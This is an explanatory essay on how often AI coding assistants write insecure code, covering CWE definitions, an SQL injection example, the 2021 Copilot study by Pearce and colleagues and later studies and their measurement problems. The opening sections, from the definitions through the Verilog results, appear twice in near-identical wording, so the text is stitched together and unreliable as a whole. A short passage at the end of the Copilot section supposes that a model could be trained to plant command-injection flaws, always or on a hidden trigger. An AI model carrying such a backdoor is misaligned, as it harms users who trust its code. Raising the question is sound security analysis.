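# Insecure code from AI coding assistants: how often, why, and whether it is deliberate

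## What counts as insecure code and how the first study counted it

A coding assistant is a tool that writes or completes code for a programmer. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first widely used assistants suggested the next line or the next ten lines as the programmer typed, like the autocomplete on a phone. The best known was GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released in June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". Coding agents, which came later, edit files, run commands and test their own work over many steps, so a person may never read some of the code they write. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a suite of security tests for language models, cites a 2023 Microsoft figure that Copilot had written 46% of the code its users pushed to GitHub.

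Some of that code is insecure. The amount depends on how insecure code is defined and counted, and the terms for both predate the assistants.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the CWE list

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that somebody can exploit, harming the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A program can contain a weakness and still be safe in practice if an attacker can't reach it, for instance because only the program's owner ever types anything into it.

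MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, keeps a public list of such mistakes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each kind of weakness a number. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, 956 of them weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE also publishes a yearly Top 25 of the most dangerous weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reports that MITRE compiled the 2025 edition from the weaknesses behind 39,080 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and that SQL injection came second.

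SQL injection, number 89 on the list, is a good example to keep in mind, because the flawed version and the safe version are about equally long. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a web shop lets a user look up one of their own items by name:

```
# Joined: the user's text becomes part of the command
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'"
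cursor.execute(query)

# Parameterised: the user's text stays data
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (user, name))
```

With ordinary input both versions return the same rows. But suppose a user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box, which is the attack in MITRE's *CWE-89*. In the joined version, the quotation mark in that text closes the string early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition now ends in `OR 'a'='a'`, which is always true, so the database returns every item of every owner. On some database servers, a variant of this attack deletes the whole table. In the parameterised version, the database gets the command and the values separately, so it treats wiley's text as an item name and finds no match. Parameters do not cover everything, because some parts of a query cannot take them, as GitHub warns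 in *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022).

A programmer who tries out the joined version will usually see it work. About the only hint of a problem in normal use is a customer name like O'Reilly, because the apostrophe breaks the query. You can therefore learn little about whether code is secure by testing whether it does its job.

The same code can match several entries in the CWE list, because the list is a tree in which general entries contain more specific ones. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic study of the security of Copilot's code, gives the example of a short shopping-list program in C. The program asks the user how many items the list will have and allocates memory for that many without checking that the number is reasonable. This is improper input validation (CWE-20), the narrower "improper validation of specified quantity in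 input" (CWE-1284), memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). If the user enters -1, an integer also wraps around (CWE-190). A study could report this as one insecure program or as five findings.

### How a model comes to write flawed code

A language model writes code the same way it writes other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The first Copilot used a model from the Codex family. According to Pearce and colleagues, such a model produces the completion that best matches the code before it, which is not necessarily the best code by any measure of quality or security. If public programs often build SQL queries by joining strings, the model is likely to do the same.

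A model learns which code is likely from its training data, the text its developer trains it on. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the training data for Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In May 2020 they collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of these filters concerned security. Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex, so its exact data may have differed, but GitHub acknowledged at the time that the public code in Copilot's training data included insecure patterns.

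The date when the training data was collected also matters. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. For Codex this was May 2020, thirteen months before Copilot's release. If maintainers fixed a newly discovered flaw in a popular software package during those months, the training data would not include the corrected version. An assistant that suggests an old version of a dependency, which is a package that a program installs and relies on, can make the program insecure even if the program's own code has no flaws.

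The training cutoff does not explain all of the outdated code. When Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for code to store users' passwords, it often used MD5, a scrambling method that programmers once considered safe but security specialists had abandoned long before 2020. It also often used a single round of SHA-256, a stronger method that was no longer good enough either. Pearce and colleagues attributed this to old, unmaintained programs in public repositories. If so, a later cutoff would help only to the extent that newer code outweighs the old.

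Chance also affects the choice of each fragment, so the same prompt can produce different programs. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when they drew 100 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. One flawed answer is therefore weak evidence about an assistant. Researchers can instead measure a vulnerable rate, which is the share of a model's answers that contain a weakness, for a stated set of tasks and way of judging.

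### Pearce and colleagues' test of Copilot

Chen and colleagues had warned that Codex can write vulnerable code and that qualified people should review its output. But they had checked only a few encryption settings, and they called for a larger study of the most common flaws. Pearce and colleagues at New York University and the University of Calgary ran one in the summer of 2021, when Copilot was still a technical preview.

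The study started from MITRE's Top 25 weaknesses for 2021 and dropped seven that its method could not handle or that overlapped with others, leaving eighteen. For instance, a scanner can detect cross-site request forgery only by comparing the code in the browser with the code on the server, and missing authorisation is usually a design fault.

For each of these they wrote three scenarios, which were short, unfinished programs in Python or C with a gap for Copilot to fill. One was a web page that should remove a visitor's email address from a mailing list. Another was a C program that should list the contents of a folder named by the user. Some scenarios came from MITRE's examples, some came from the scanning tool's documentation, and they made up the rest. None contained the weakness at the start, but a naive answer that worked could introduce it.

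The researchers then manually asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions per scenario. Copilot gave each suggestion a confidence score and offered the highest-scoring one by default. The researchers inserted every suggestion into the unfinished program, used a script to fix minor errors such as a missing brace, and discarded duplicates and any that still didn't compile.

The researchers checked the remaining programs with CodeQL, a GitHub tool for static analysis, which means scanning source code for known bad patterns without running it. They set CodeQL to look only for the weakness each scenario was about. In 14 of these 54 scenarios CodeQL could not decide, so they read the programs themselves. When in doubt, they counted a program as safe. If Copilot built an SQL query by joining strings but stopped before sending it to the database, the program passed. If it handed the job to a function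 that did not exist, they assumed the function would have been safe.

The researchers added two smaller sets of scenarios. One had 17 versions of a single SQL task, to see how wording and surrounding code change the result. The other had 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and covered six hardware weaknesses. No suitable scanner existed for the Verilog scenarios, so the researchers judged all 18 by eye.

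| Set | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Rate | Top suggestion vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common weaknesses, C | 25 | 513 | 258 | 50.3% | 13 |
| 18 common weaknesses, Python | 29 | 571 | 219 | 38.4% | 11 |
| One SQL task in 17 versions, Python | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% | 4 |
| Six hardware weaknesses, Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% | 7 |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% | 35 |

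This is where the often repeated "about 40%" comes from. (Pearce and colleagues give 40.73% in their discussion, which would be three more vulnerable programs than their sets add up to, a difference too small to matter.) Nearly a quarter of the 1,689 programs answer the same SQL task, so the better figure for a range of weaknesses is the main set's 44% (477 of 1,084 programs).

The 44% is an average over flaws that appeared at very different rates. In the three scenarios on NULL pointers, where a C program uses a memory address without checking that it is valid, 58 of 66 programs had the flaw. Operating-system command injection, which is similar to SQL injection but puts the user's text into a system command, appeared in 55 of 66. SQL injection appeared in 33 of 57, and cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's input without making it harmless, in 12 of 63. If Pearce and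 colleagues had tested the same Copilot in the same month only on cross-site scripting, they would have reported 19%, and if only on NULL pointers, 88%.

The comparison between languages has the same problem. C did worse than Python, but many of the C scenarios test for memory-handling mistakes that a Python programmer can hardly make, so the gap reflects the choice of weaknesses as well as Copilot's skill in each language. I would not read the low Verilog figure as a sign of safety.

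## What counts as insecure code and how the first study counted it

A coding assistant writes or completes code for a programmer using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first widely used assistants worked like the autocomplete on a phone, suggesting the next line or the next ten lines as the programmer typed. The best known was GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released in June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". Coding agents, which came later, edit files, run commands and test their own work over many steps, so a person may never read some of the lines they write. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a suite of security tests for language models, cites a 2023 Microsoft figure that Copilot had written 46% of the code its users pushed to GitHub.

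Some of the code that AI assistants write is insecure. How much depends on the definition of insecure and the method of counting. The terms for describing insecure code are older than the assistants.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the CWE list

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that somebody can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. A program can contain a weakness and still be safe in practice, for instance if only its owner ever types anything into it.

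MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the government, keeps a public, numbered list of such mistakes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses among its 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE also publishes a yearly Top 25 of the most dangerous weaknesses. SQL injection came second in the 2025 edition, which MITRE compiled from the weaknesses behind 39,080 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

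SQL injection, number 89 on the list, is a good example to keep in mind, because the flawed version and the safe version are about equally long. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a web shop lets users look up one of their own items by name:

```
# Joined: the user's text becomes part of the command
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'"
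cursor.execute(query)

# Parameterised: the user's text stays data
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (user, name))
```

With ordinary input both versions return the same rows. But suppose a user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box, which is the attack in MITRE's *CWE-89*. In the joined version, the quotation mark after `name` closes the string early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition now ends in `OR 'a'='a'`, which is always true, so the database returns every item of every owner. On some database servers, a variant of this attack deletes the contents of the table. In the parameterised version, the database gets the command and the values separately, so it treats wiley's text as an item name and finds no match. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that some parts of a query cannot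 take parameters.

A programmer who tries out the joined version will usually see it work. In normal use, about the only hint of the flaw is that the query breaks when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, as in O'Reilly. Code can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable to attack.

Weaknesses are hard to count consistently because the CWE list is a tree in which general entries contain more specific ones. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic study of the security of Copilot's code, gives the example of a short shopping-list program in C. The program asks how many items the list will have and allocates that much memory without checking that the number is reasonable. This is improper input validation (CWE-20) and, more specifically, improper validation of a quantity (CWE-1284). It is also memory allocation with an excessive size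 (CWE-789) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). If a user enters -1, an integer also wraps around (CWE-190). One could report this as one insecure program or as five findings.

### How a model comes to write flawed code

A language model writes code the same way it writes other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The first Copilot used a model from the Codex family. Pearce and colleagues explain that such a model produces the completion that best matches the code before it, which is not necessarily the best or most secure code. If public programs often build SQL queries by joining strings, the model is likely to do the same.

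A model learns which code is likely from its training data, the text on which a developer trains it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the training data for Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In May 2020 they collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of these filters screened for security. Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex, so its exact training data may have differed, but GitHub acknowledged at the time that the public code in that data included insecure patterns.

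The date when the training data was collected also matters. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. For the Codex code this was May 2020, thirteen months before Copilot's release. If someone found a flaw in a popular software package during those months and its maintainers fixed it, the training data would include neither the discovery nor the fix. An assistant that names an old version of a dependency, which is a package that a program installs and relies on, can make the program insecure even if the program's own code has no flaws.

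The cutoff doesn't explain every outdated habit, because much outdated code was already outdated well before it. When Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for code to store users' passwords, it often used MD5, a scrambling method that programmers once considered safe but security specialists had given up on long before 2020. It also often used a single round of the stronger method SHA-256, which was no longer good enough either. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to old, unmaintained programs that remain in public repositories. If they are right, a later cutoff would help only to the extent that newer code outweighs the old.

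The choice of each fragment also involves chance, so the same prompt can give different programs on different tries. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when they drew 100 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. One flawed answer is therefore weak evidence about an assistant. Researchers can instead measure a vulnerable rate, the share of a model's answers that contain a weakness, for a stated set of tasks and a stated way of judging.

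### The 2021 test of Copilot

Chen and colleagues had warned that Codex can write vulnerable code and that qualified people should review its output. But their own check covered only a few encryption settings, and they called for a larger study of the most common flaws. Pearce and colleagues, at New York University and the University of Calgary, carried one out in the summer of 2021, when Copilot was still a technical preview.

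The first study started from MITRE's Top 25 software weaknesses for 2021 and dropped seven that its method could not handle or that overlapped with others, leaving eighteen. For instance, a scanner can detect cross-site request forgery only by comparing the code in the browser with the code on the server, and missing authorisation is usually a fault in a program's design.

For each of these they prepared three scenarios, which were short, unfinished programs in Python or C with a gap for Copilot to fill. One was a web page that should remove a visitor's email address from a database. Another was a C program that should list the contents of a folder the user names. Some scenarios came from MITRE's examples, some came from the scanning tool's documentation, and they made up the rest. None contained the weakness at the start, but in each one a naive, working answer could introduce it.

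Then they manually requested up to 25 suggestions per scenario from Copilot, which gave each one a confidence score and offered the highest-scoring one by default. The researchers inserted every suggestion into the unfinished program, used a script to fix minor errors such as a missing brace, and discarded duplicates and any that still did not compile.

The researchers checked the remaining programs with CodeQL, a GitHub tool for static analysis (scanning source code for known bad patterns without running it). They set it to look only for the weakness each scenario was about. In 14 of these 54 scenarios, CodeQL could not determine whether the weakness was present, so they read the programs themselves. When in doubt, they counted a program as safe. For example, a program passed if Copilot built an SQL query by joining strings but stopped before sending it to the database. If Copilot's code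 relied on a function that did not exist, they assumed the function would have been safe.

The researchers added two smaller sets of scenarios. One had 17 versions of a single SQL task, which they used to see how wording and surrounding code change the result. The other had 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and covered six hardware weaknesses. Scanners for hardware weaknesses were rudimentary, so the researchers judged all the Verilog code by eye.

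| Set | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Rate | Top suggestion vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common weaknesses, C | 25 | 513 | 258 | 50.3% | 13 |
| Common weaknesses, Python | 29 | 571 | 219 | 38.4% | 11 |
| One SQL task in 17 versions, Python | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% | 4 |
| Hardware weaknesses, Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% | 7 |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% | 35 |

This is where the often repeated "about 40%" comes from. (Pearce and colleagues give 40.73% in their discussion, which implies three more vulnerable programs than their sets add up to, but the difference is too small to matter.) Nearly a quarter of the 1,689 programs answer the same SQL task, so the main set's rate of 44% (477 of 1,084 programs) is a better measure across a range of weaknesses.

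The 44% combines very different rates for different flaws. In the three scenarios on NULL pointers, where a C program uses a memory address without checking that it is valid, 58 of 66 programs had the flaw. Operating-system command injection, which is similar to SQL injection but puts the user's text into a system command, appeared in 55 of 66. SQL injection appeared in 33 of 57, and cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's input without making it harmless, appeared in 12 of 63. With the same Copilot in the same month, Pearce and colleagues would have reported 19% if they had studied only cross-site scripting and 88% if they had studied only NULL pointers.

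The comparison between languages has the same problem. C came out worse than Python, but many of the C scenarios test for memory-handling mistakes that a Python programmer can rarely make, so the gap reflects the choice of weaknesses as well as Copilot's skill in each language. The low Verilog figure is weak evidence of safety because Copilot had trouble writing valid Verilog. It produced about 11 usable programs per scenario, against 20 for C and Python, and the study excluded code that did not compile. Three scenarios about checking a password yielded only seven usable programs in total.

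Few programmers look through 25 suggestions, so the top one matters most, and beginners in particular may trust it. The top suggestion was flawed in 24 of the 54 main scenarios. A high confidence score did not mean the code was safe. The highest score for a flawed top suggestion was 0.96, in a NULL-pointer scenario where all 24 programs had the weakness. The highest-scoring safe suggestions reached 0.91.

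### What the 40% leaves out

Pearce and colleagues chose only scenarios that left room for a particular well-known mistake. Their figure therefore measures how often Copilot made the mistake in those scenarios, not the share of insecure code in everything it wrote for its users, much of which did not involve passwords or databases. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary that introduced the study to readers of *Communications of the ACM*, also cautions that the test cases were synthetic and that the amount of unsafe code in practice might differ.

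That choice of tasks raises the measured rate, but the researchers also checked each program for only one weakness, which lowers it. For example, a login function tested for SQL injection would count as safe if it avoided that flaw, even if it stored passwords badly. Many of the generated files did have more than one flaw. The published counts don't show which of the two effects is larger.

The study also didn't check whether the programs worked. If a scenario asked for code to delete a record and Copilot wrote code that updated it instead, the study still classified the code as vulnerable or not vulnerable. A model could therefore do well on such a test by writing useless code. This matters a lot when comparing two assistants, or the same assistant before and after an attempt to make it safer.

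The researchers did not attack the programs either. They counted weaknesses, by MITRE's definitions, although they used the word "vulnerable" and it stuck. They also had no human programmers do the same tasks, so the 40% figure cannot show whether Copilot was worse than the people whose code it learned from.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,689 programs, because they came from only 89 scenarios and suggestions for the same scenario resemble each other. Treating the 54 main scenarios as a random draw, which they were not, gives a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 58% for the share of top suggestions that were flawed (24 of 54). Pearce and colleagues say the samples may be too few for statistical conclusions. They could not see inside Copilot, which had no version number, and they archived every suggestion because Copilot might not produce the same ones again.

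That number describes a 2021 preview that GitHub has long since replaced, but later work has reused the study's design. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* also gives Meta's Llama 3 models prompts that are likely to bring out insecure code and judges the answers with static analysis. *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, a literature review by Livshits (2026), cites newer work by Yan and colleagues in which the rate of vulnerable code still varied from 9.8% to 42.1% across models.

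Pearce and colleagues suggested that Copilot repeats the bugs that are most common in public code, though they knew of no study that had measured how secure that code is. They had no reason to ask whether the flaws were deliberate, but one of their results shows why someone else might. In the scenario about listing a folder, all 21 valid programs were open to command injection. Repeating common bugs would be enough to explain that. But if someone had trained a model to plant this flaw, either always or only when the prompt contained some irrelevant feature (a trigger), the programs could look exactly the same. So anyone who relies on an assistant needs to find out how often it writes insecure code on the tasks they give it, why it does so, and whether someone intended it to.

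## Choosing the coding tasks for a test

Much of the variation in published rates of vulnerable code comes from the choice of tasks. Some researchers write scenarios where a particular flaw is easy to introduce, as Pearce and colleagues did in 2021. Others write everyday programming requests that don't mention security. A third group collects code that people have already produced with an assistant, from public projects or chat logs.

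Scenarios that invite a flaw are efficient. If only one ordinary request in twenty gives an assistant the chance to write an SQL injection vulnerability, a tester who uses ordinary requests needs twenty answers, on average, to get one that is informative. Other testers can also repeat the scenarios on a new model. But the resulting rate, like the 2021 figure, doesn't account for how often such situations come up in real work. Everyday requests are closer to what assistants receive, although someone still has to make them up. Code from real projects is the most realistic, but the tester usually can't see the prompt or how much a person changed the code afterwards.

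### Scenarios built to invite a flaw

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) compared the security of code from seven tools: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The 81 Python prompts came from LLMSecEval, a set other researchers made by rewriting Pearce and colleagues' scenarios in plain English. Each prompt tests for one of 12 weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 Top 25 without naming it. One asks for a function that runs when a user uploads an image, converts the image to text and stores it in a database. The prompt doesn't mention checking that the file is an image, and code without that check lets an attacker upload something else.

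Of the 567 answers, 492 (87%) had at least one vulnerability. CodeWhisperer had the lowest rate, 73%, and the other six tools ranged from 85% to 90%.

Copilot's rate on Python scenarios of the same origin was 38% in 2021, but the difference doesn't show that assistants got worse, because the two studies counted flaws differently. Pearce and colleagues checked each program for one weakness, while Morkonda and colleagues checked every answer for all 12 and found many flaws unrelated to the prompt's target. The most common flaw, exposure of sensitive information, accounts for 381 of the 995 findings, mostly from prompts aimed at other weaknesses. In 69% of the 381, the tool had written a small web application with Flask, a Python framework, and left its debug mode on. Debug mode gives the developer a browser console that can run any code, which is dangerous if the developer forgets to switch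 it off before publishing the site. This setting makes up about a quarter of all findings. CodeWhisperer never switched it on, which may explain some of its lead.

### Requests that sound like ordinary work

*AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) tested six models in February 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. Its 89 prompts call for Python or JavaScript and never mention security. One is for a page that searches a database for users by name. Another is for link previews in a chat application, which require the program to fetch whatever address a user supplies. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 534 samples.

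Cankurt ran five scanners over the samples and checked the 1,173 findings by hand. He kept a finding only if somebody could exploit the code in a realistic deployment, and rejected 998. That left 134 samples, or 25.1%, with a vulnerability. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate at 19.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick shared the highest at 29.2%. The most common flaw was server-side request forgery, which is the danger in the link-preview task. An attacker supplies an address inside the company's own network, and the server fetches it.

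The prompts are worded like ordinary work requests, but Cankurt picked them to cover every category of the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web application risks. None of them covers a task where security doesn't matter, such as changing a chart's colours, so the 25% is still a rate only for security-relevant tasks.

The study is also one person's work, published on his own website without peer review, although he released the prompts and the answers. Chance could explain the 10-point gap between the best and worst models, which Cankurt calls hard to ignore. The best model gave 17 vulnerable answers and the worst gave 26, out of 89 each, and a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to +23 points.

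The published numbers can't show how much of the drop from 87% to 25% comes from newer models and how much from different prompts and stricter judging.

### Code that people have already written with an assistant

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, object that invented prompts may not resemble what programmers really ask, and that models may have seen questions from public forums, with answers, in training. They instead used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT wrote code in 82,843 of these conversations. Versions of GPT-3.5 wrote about three quarters of that code, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The researchers scanned the code in six languages with 648 pattern rules.

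The paper reports its results by type of weakness, and the rates are mostly far lower than in the designed tests. Of 264 conversations with code that used hashing, the scrambling that protects passwords, 54 (20%) broke at least one rule, usually by using MD5 or another outdated method. Of 970 conversations with SQL code, 61 (6%) showed signs of SQL injection. The paper gives this rate as 3.93%, which does not match its counts. Of 3,032 conversations with code that generated random numbers, 17 (0.6%) used a predictable generator where security depended on the number.

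The SQL figure is much lower than in the 2021 test, where 33 of 57 Copilot programs were open to SQL injection. Part of the difference may come from flaws that pattern rules miss, and the models were different too. But many people who ask ChatGPT for a query probably want a report from their own database, and a query with no outside text can't be injected.

Chat logs don't show whether people used the code a model wrote. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied code that had been added to projects. Files aren't marked as written by an assistant, so the researchers searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" in comments and project descriptions. Two of them independently reviewed the results and removed solutions to programming exercises. That left 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 of them from Copilot. Most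 of the code dates from 2022 and 2023.

They scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool for its language, then checked the warnings by hand, partly to make sure the assistant had written the flagged lines. They confirmed weaknesses in 124 of 419 Python files and 76 of 314 JavaScript files, 200 files in all (27.3%). The 628 weaknesses fall into 43 types. The most common was predictable random numbers, with 114 cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found hardly any of these, but they counted random numbers only where the numbers served a security purpose, so the two teams probably used different criteria.

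Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran a similar search in February 2024, mostly for files that credit ChatGPT. CodeQL flagged a weakness in 861 of 7,117 files, or 12.1%, less than half the rate in the other search. They used one scanner instead of two and do not report removing programming exercises, and either difference could have lowered the rate. They also treated everything below the crediting comment as the assistant's work, but the first flaw came a median of 43 lines after the comment, so a person may have written some of the flawed lines.

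Both studies depend on programmers who say they used an assistant. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that this over-represents students, beginners and unusually careful documenters, and Fu and colleagues found that most of their projects were small and little known. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, partly avoided these problems by using the traces that newer tools leave automatically in a project's history, such as a co-author line or a tool's email address. They kept only projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and collected 302,600 commits (saved changes) from five assistants. They scanned the code before and after each commit to separate the flaws the assistant added from those already there.

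Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits added at least one problem of any kind. Style and maintenance issues made up 89.3% of the problems, so the share of commits that added a security flaw must be lower.

### Why nobody can average the published rates

| Study | Year | Models | Tasks | Judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, main set | 2021 | Copilot preview | 54 scenarios, each inviting one weakness | CodeQL and reading, one weakness per program | 44% of programs |
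| Morkonda and colleagues | 2026 | Seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet | 81 Python prompts, each inviting one weakness | CodeQL and GPT-4o, 12 weaknesses per program | 73–90% of programs, by tool |
| Cankurt | 2026 | Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 everyday-sounding requests for web code | Five scanners, every finding checked by hand | 19–29% of programs, by model |
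| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ChatGPT | Real conversations | Pattern rules, some findings checked by hand | 20% where code hashes data, 6% where it uses SQL |
| Fu and colleagues | 2023 | Copilot, CodeWhisperer, Codeium | Files in GitHub projects | Two scanners, findings checked by hand | 27% of files |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 2025 | Mostly ChatGPT | Files in GitHub projects | CodeQL | 12% of files |
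| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Five assistants, including Copilot and Claude | Commits in projects with 100 stars or more | Scanners, before and after each commit | 7.5–14.8% of commits, by assistant, with a problem of any kind |

The years are those of publication, and the code is often a year or two older. The figures in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged, because some are shares of files and others are shares of answers to prompts. Files are longer, so for code of the same quality they are more likely to contain a flaw. The median file that Fu and colleagues collected had 74 lines, compared with 42 for the programs in a later repeat of the 2021 Copilot test. If one in every hundred 10-line pieces of code has a flaw, independently of the others, then 4% of 40-line programs and 33% of 400-line files have at least one.

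Even within one paper, the unit can be unclear. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that 14.85% of the C and C++ programs use functions known to be unsafe. That figure is 581 flagged snippets divided by 3,911 conversations. Dividing by the 7,526 snippets instead gives 7.7%.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a figure of 45% from the security company Veracode, which used yet another set of tasks, and tests on whole applications use still others. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of AI-written code, also concludes that the studies' security numbers are not comparable, because researchers measured security with different instruments.

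### From a test rate to an overall rate

It is possible to link the different kinds of rate, though, if one knows how often security comes up at all:

overall vulnerable rate = share of tasks where security matters × vulnerable rate on those tasks

Suppose an assistant writes vulnerable code on 40% of tasks where security matters, and those tasks make up 5% of a team's requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 50 involve security and 20 of the answers are vulnerable, so the overall rate is 2%. For a team that builds login and payment pages, security might matter in 50% of requests, and the same assistant's overall rate would be 20%.

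This assumes that the other tasks never produce a flaw. The Flask results show that they can, because debug mode appeared in answers to prompts about something else. If 1% of the remaining 950 answers were flawed, that would add about ten flawed answers and raise the overall rate to 3%. These flaws make up a larger share of the total when security tasks are rarer.

The WildChat counts allow the same calculation with real data. SQL code appeared in 970 of the 82,843 conversations (1.2%), and 6.3% of those 970 were flagged, so SQL injection appeared in 0.07% of all conversations with code. The true share is somewhat higher because the researchers scanned only six languages. Applying the 58% rate from the 2021 Copilot scenarios to the 970 conversations would have predicted about 560 flawed ones instead of 61. The vulnerable rate has to come from tasks like the ones it will be applied to, and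 a scenario designed to invite SQL injection poorly represents the average request that involves SQL.

The share is harder to find in the literature than the rate. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related submissions among more than 33,000 changes that coding agents had proposed to projects, or about 2%. This is probably too low for the purpose, because a change that adds a search box would hardly count as security-related, yet it is a classic place for SQL injection. But *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that programmers use assistants mostly for tests, documentation, boilerplate and code that connects other pieces, and still write most security-critical configuration themselves. The share for AI-written code may therefore be lower than for a project as a whole.

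A team can estimate what share of its requests are security-sensitive by drawing a random sample of past requests and marking those that ask for code that handles passwords, permissions, files or input from strangers. If 10 of 200 requests qualify, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. If exactly 40% of the answers to such requests are vulnerable, those vulnerable answers could still make up anywhere from about 1% to 4% of all answers.

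### Signs of a badly chosen set of tasks

The programming language of the tasks can change a test's result. In Schreiber and Tippe's collection, 16.2% of the Python files credited to ChatGPT had a weakness, compared with 2.5% of the TypeScript files. Language can also change how models compare. On Cankurt's Python prompts, 11.4% of GPT-5.2's answers and 31.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's were vulnerable, but on the JavaScript prompts the rate was 26.7% for both.

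A few types of weakness can dominate in the same way. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compared models on three sets of security tasks, and whether models specialised for code came out safer seemed to depend on the kinds of weakness a set emphasised. A test based only on MITRE's Top 25 can also miss common weaknesses. On one of the sets, each model's ten most frequent weaknesses came to 11 types across all the models, and 6 of those were outside the Top 25.

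The simplest way to check whether one group of findings dominates the result is to list the findings by weakness, language and task, remove the largest group and recalculate the rate. If leaving out Flask's debug mode changes the ranking of the tools, the ranking depended mostly on that one setting. It is better to report a separate rate for each weakness and to weight the rates by how often each kind of task comes up in the work the test is meant to represent.

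The model may also have seen the tasks before. Researchers publish their scenarios so that others can repeat the test, and later models may then be trained on them, perhaps with the answers. There is some evidence that this affects tests of ordinary programming skill. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving AI-written code. On HumanEval+, an extended version of the problems that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, almost all of the techniques lowered the scores of the two strongest models, by up to 9.94 points. On contest problems set after the models' knowledge cutoffs, no technique changed the scores by more than chance could explain. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training and on which the strongest had little room to improve.

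On security tasks, a model that remembers the safe solution from MITRE's examples will look better than it is, while one that learned from the flawed programs researchers have published might look worse. Changing the names and setting of each task, or writing a few new ones, gives a partial check. If the rate of insecure code on the new versions is very different, the model was probably recalling some of the old ones. Kadam found that few studies deal with the problem.

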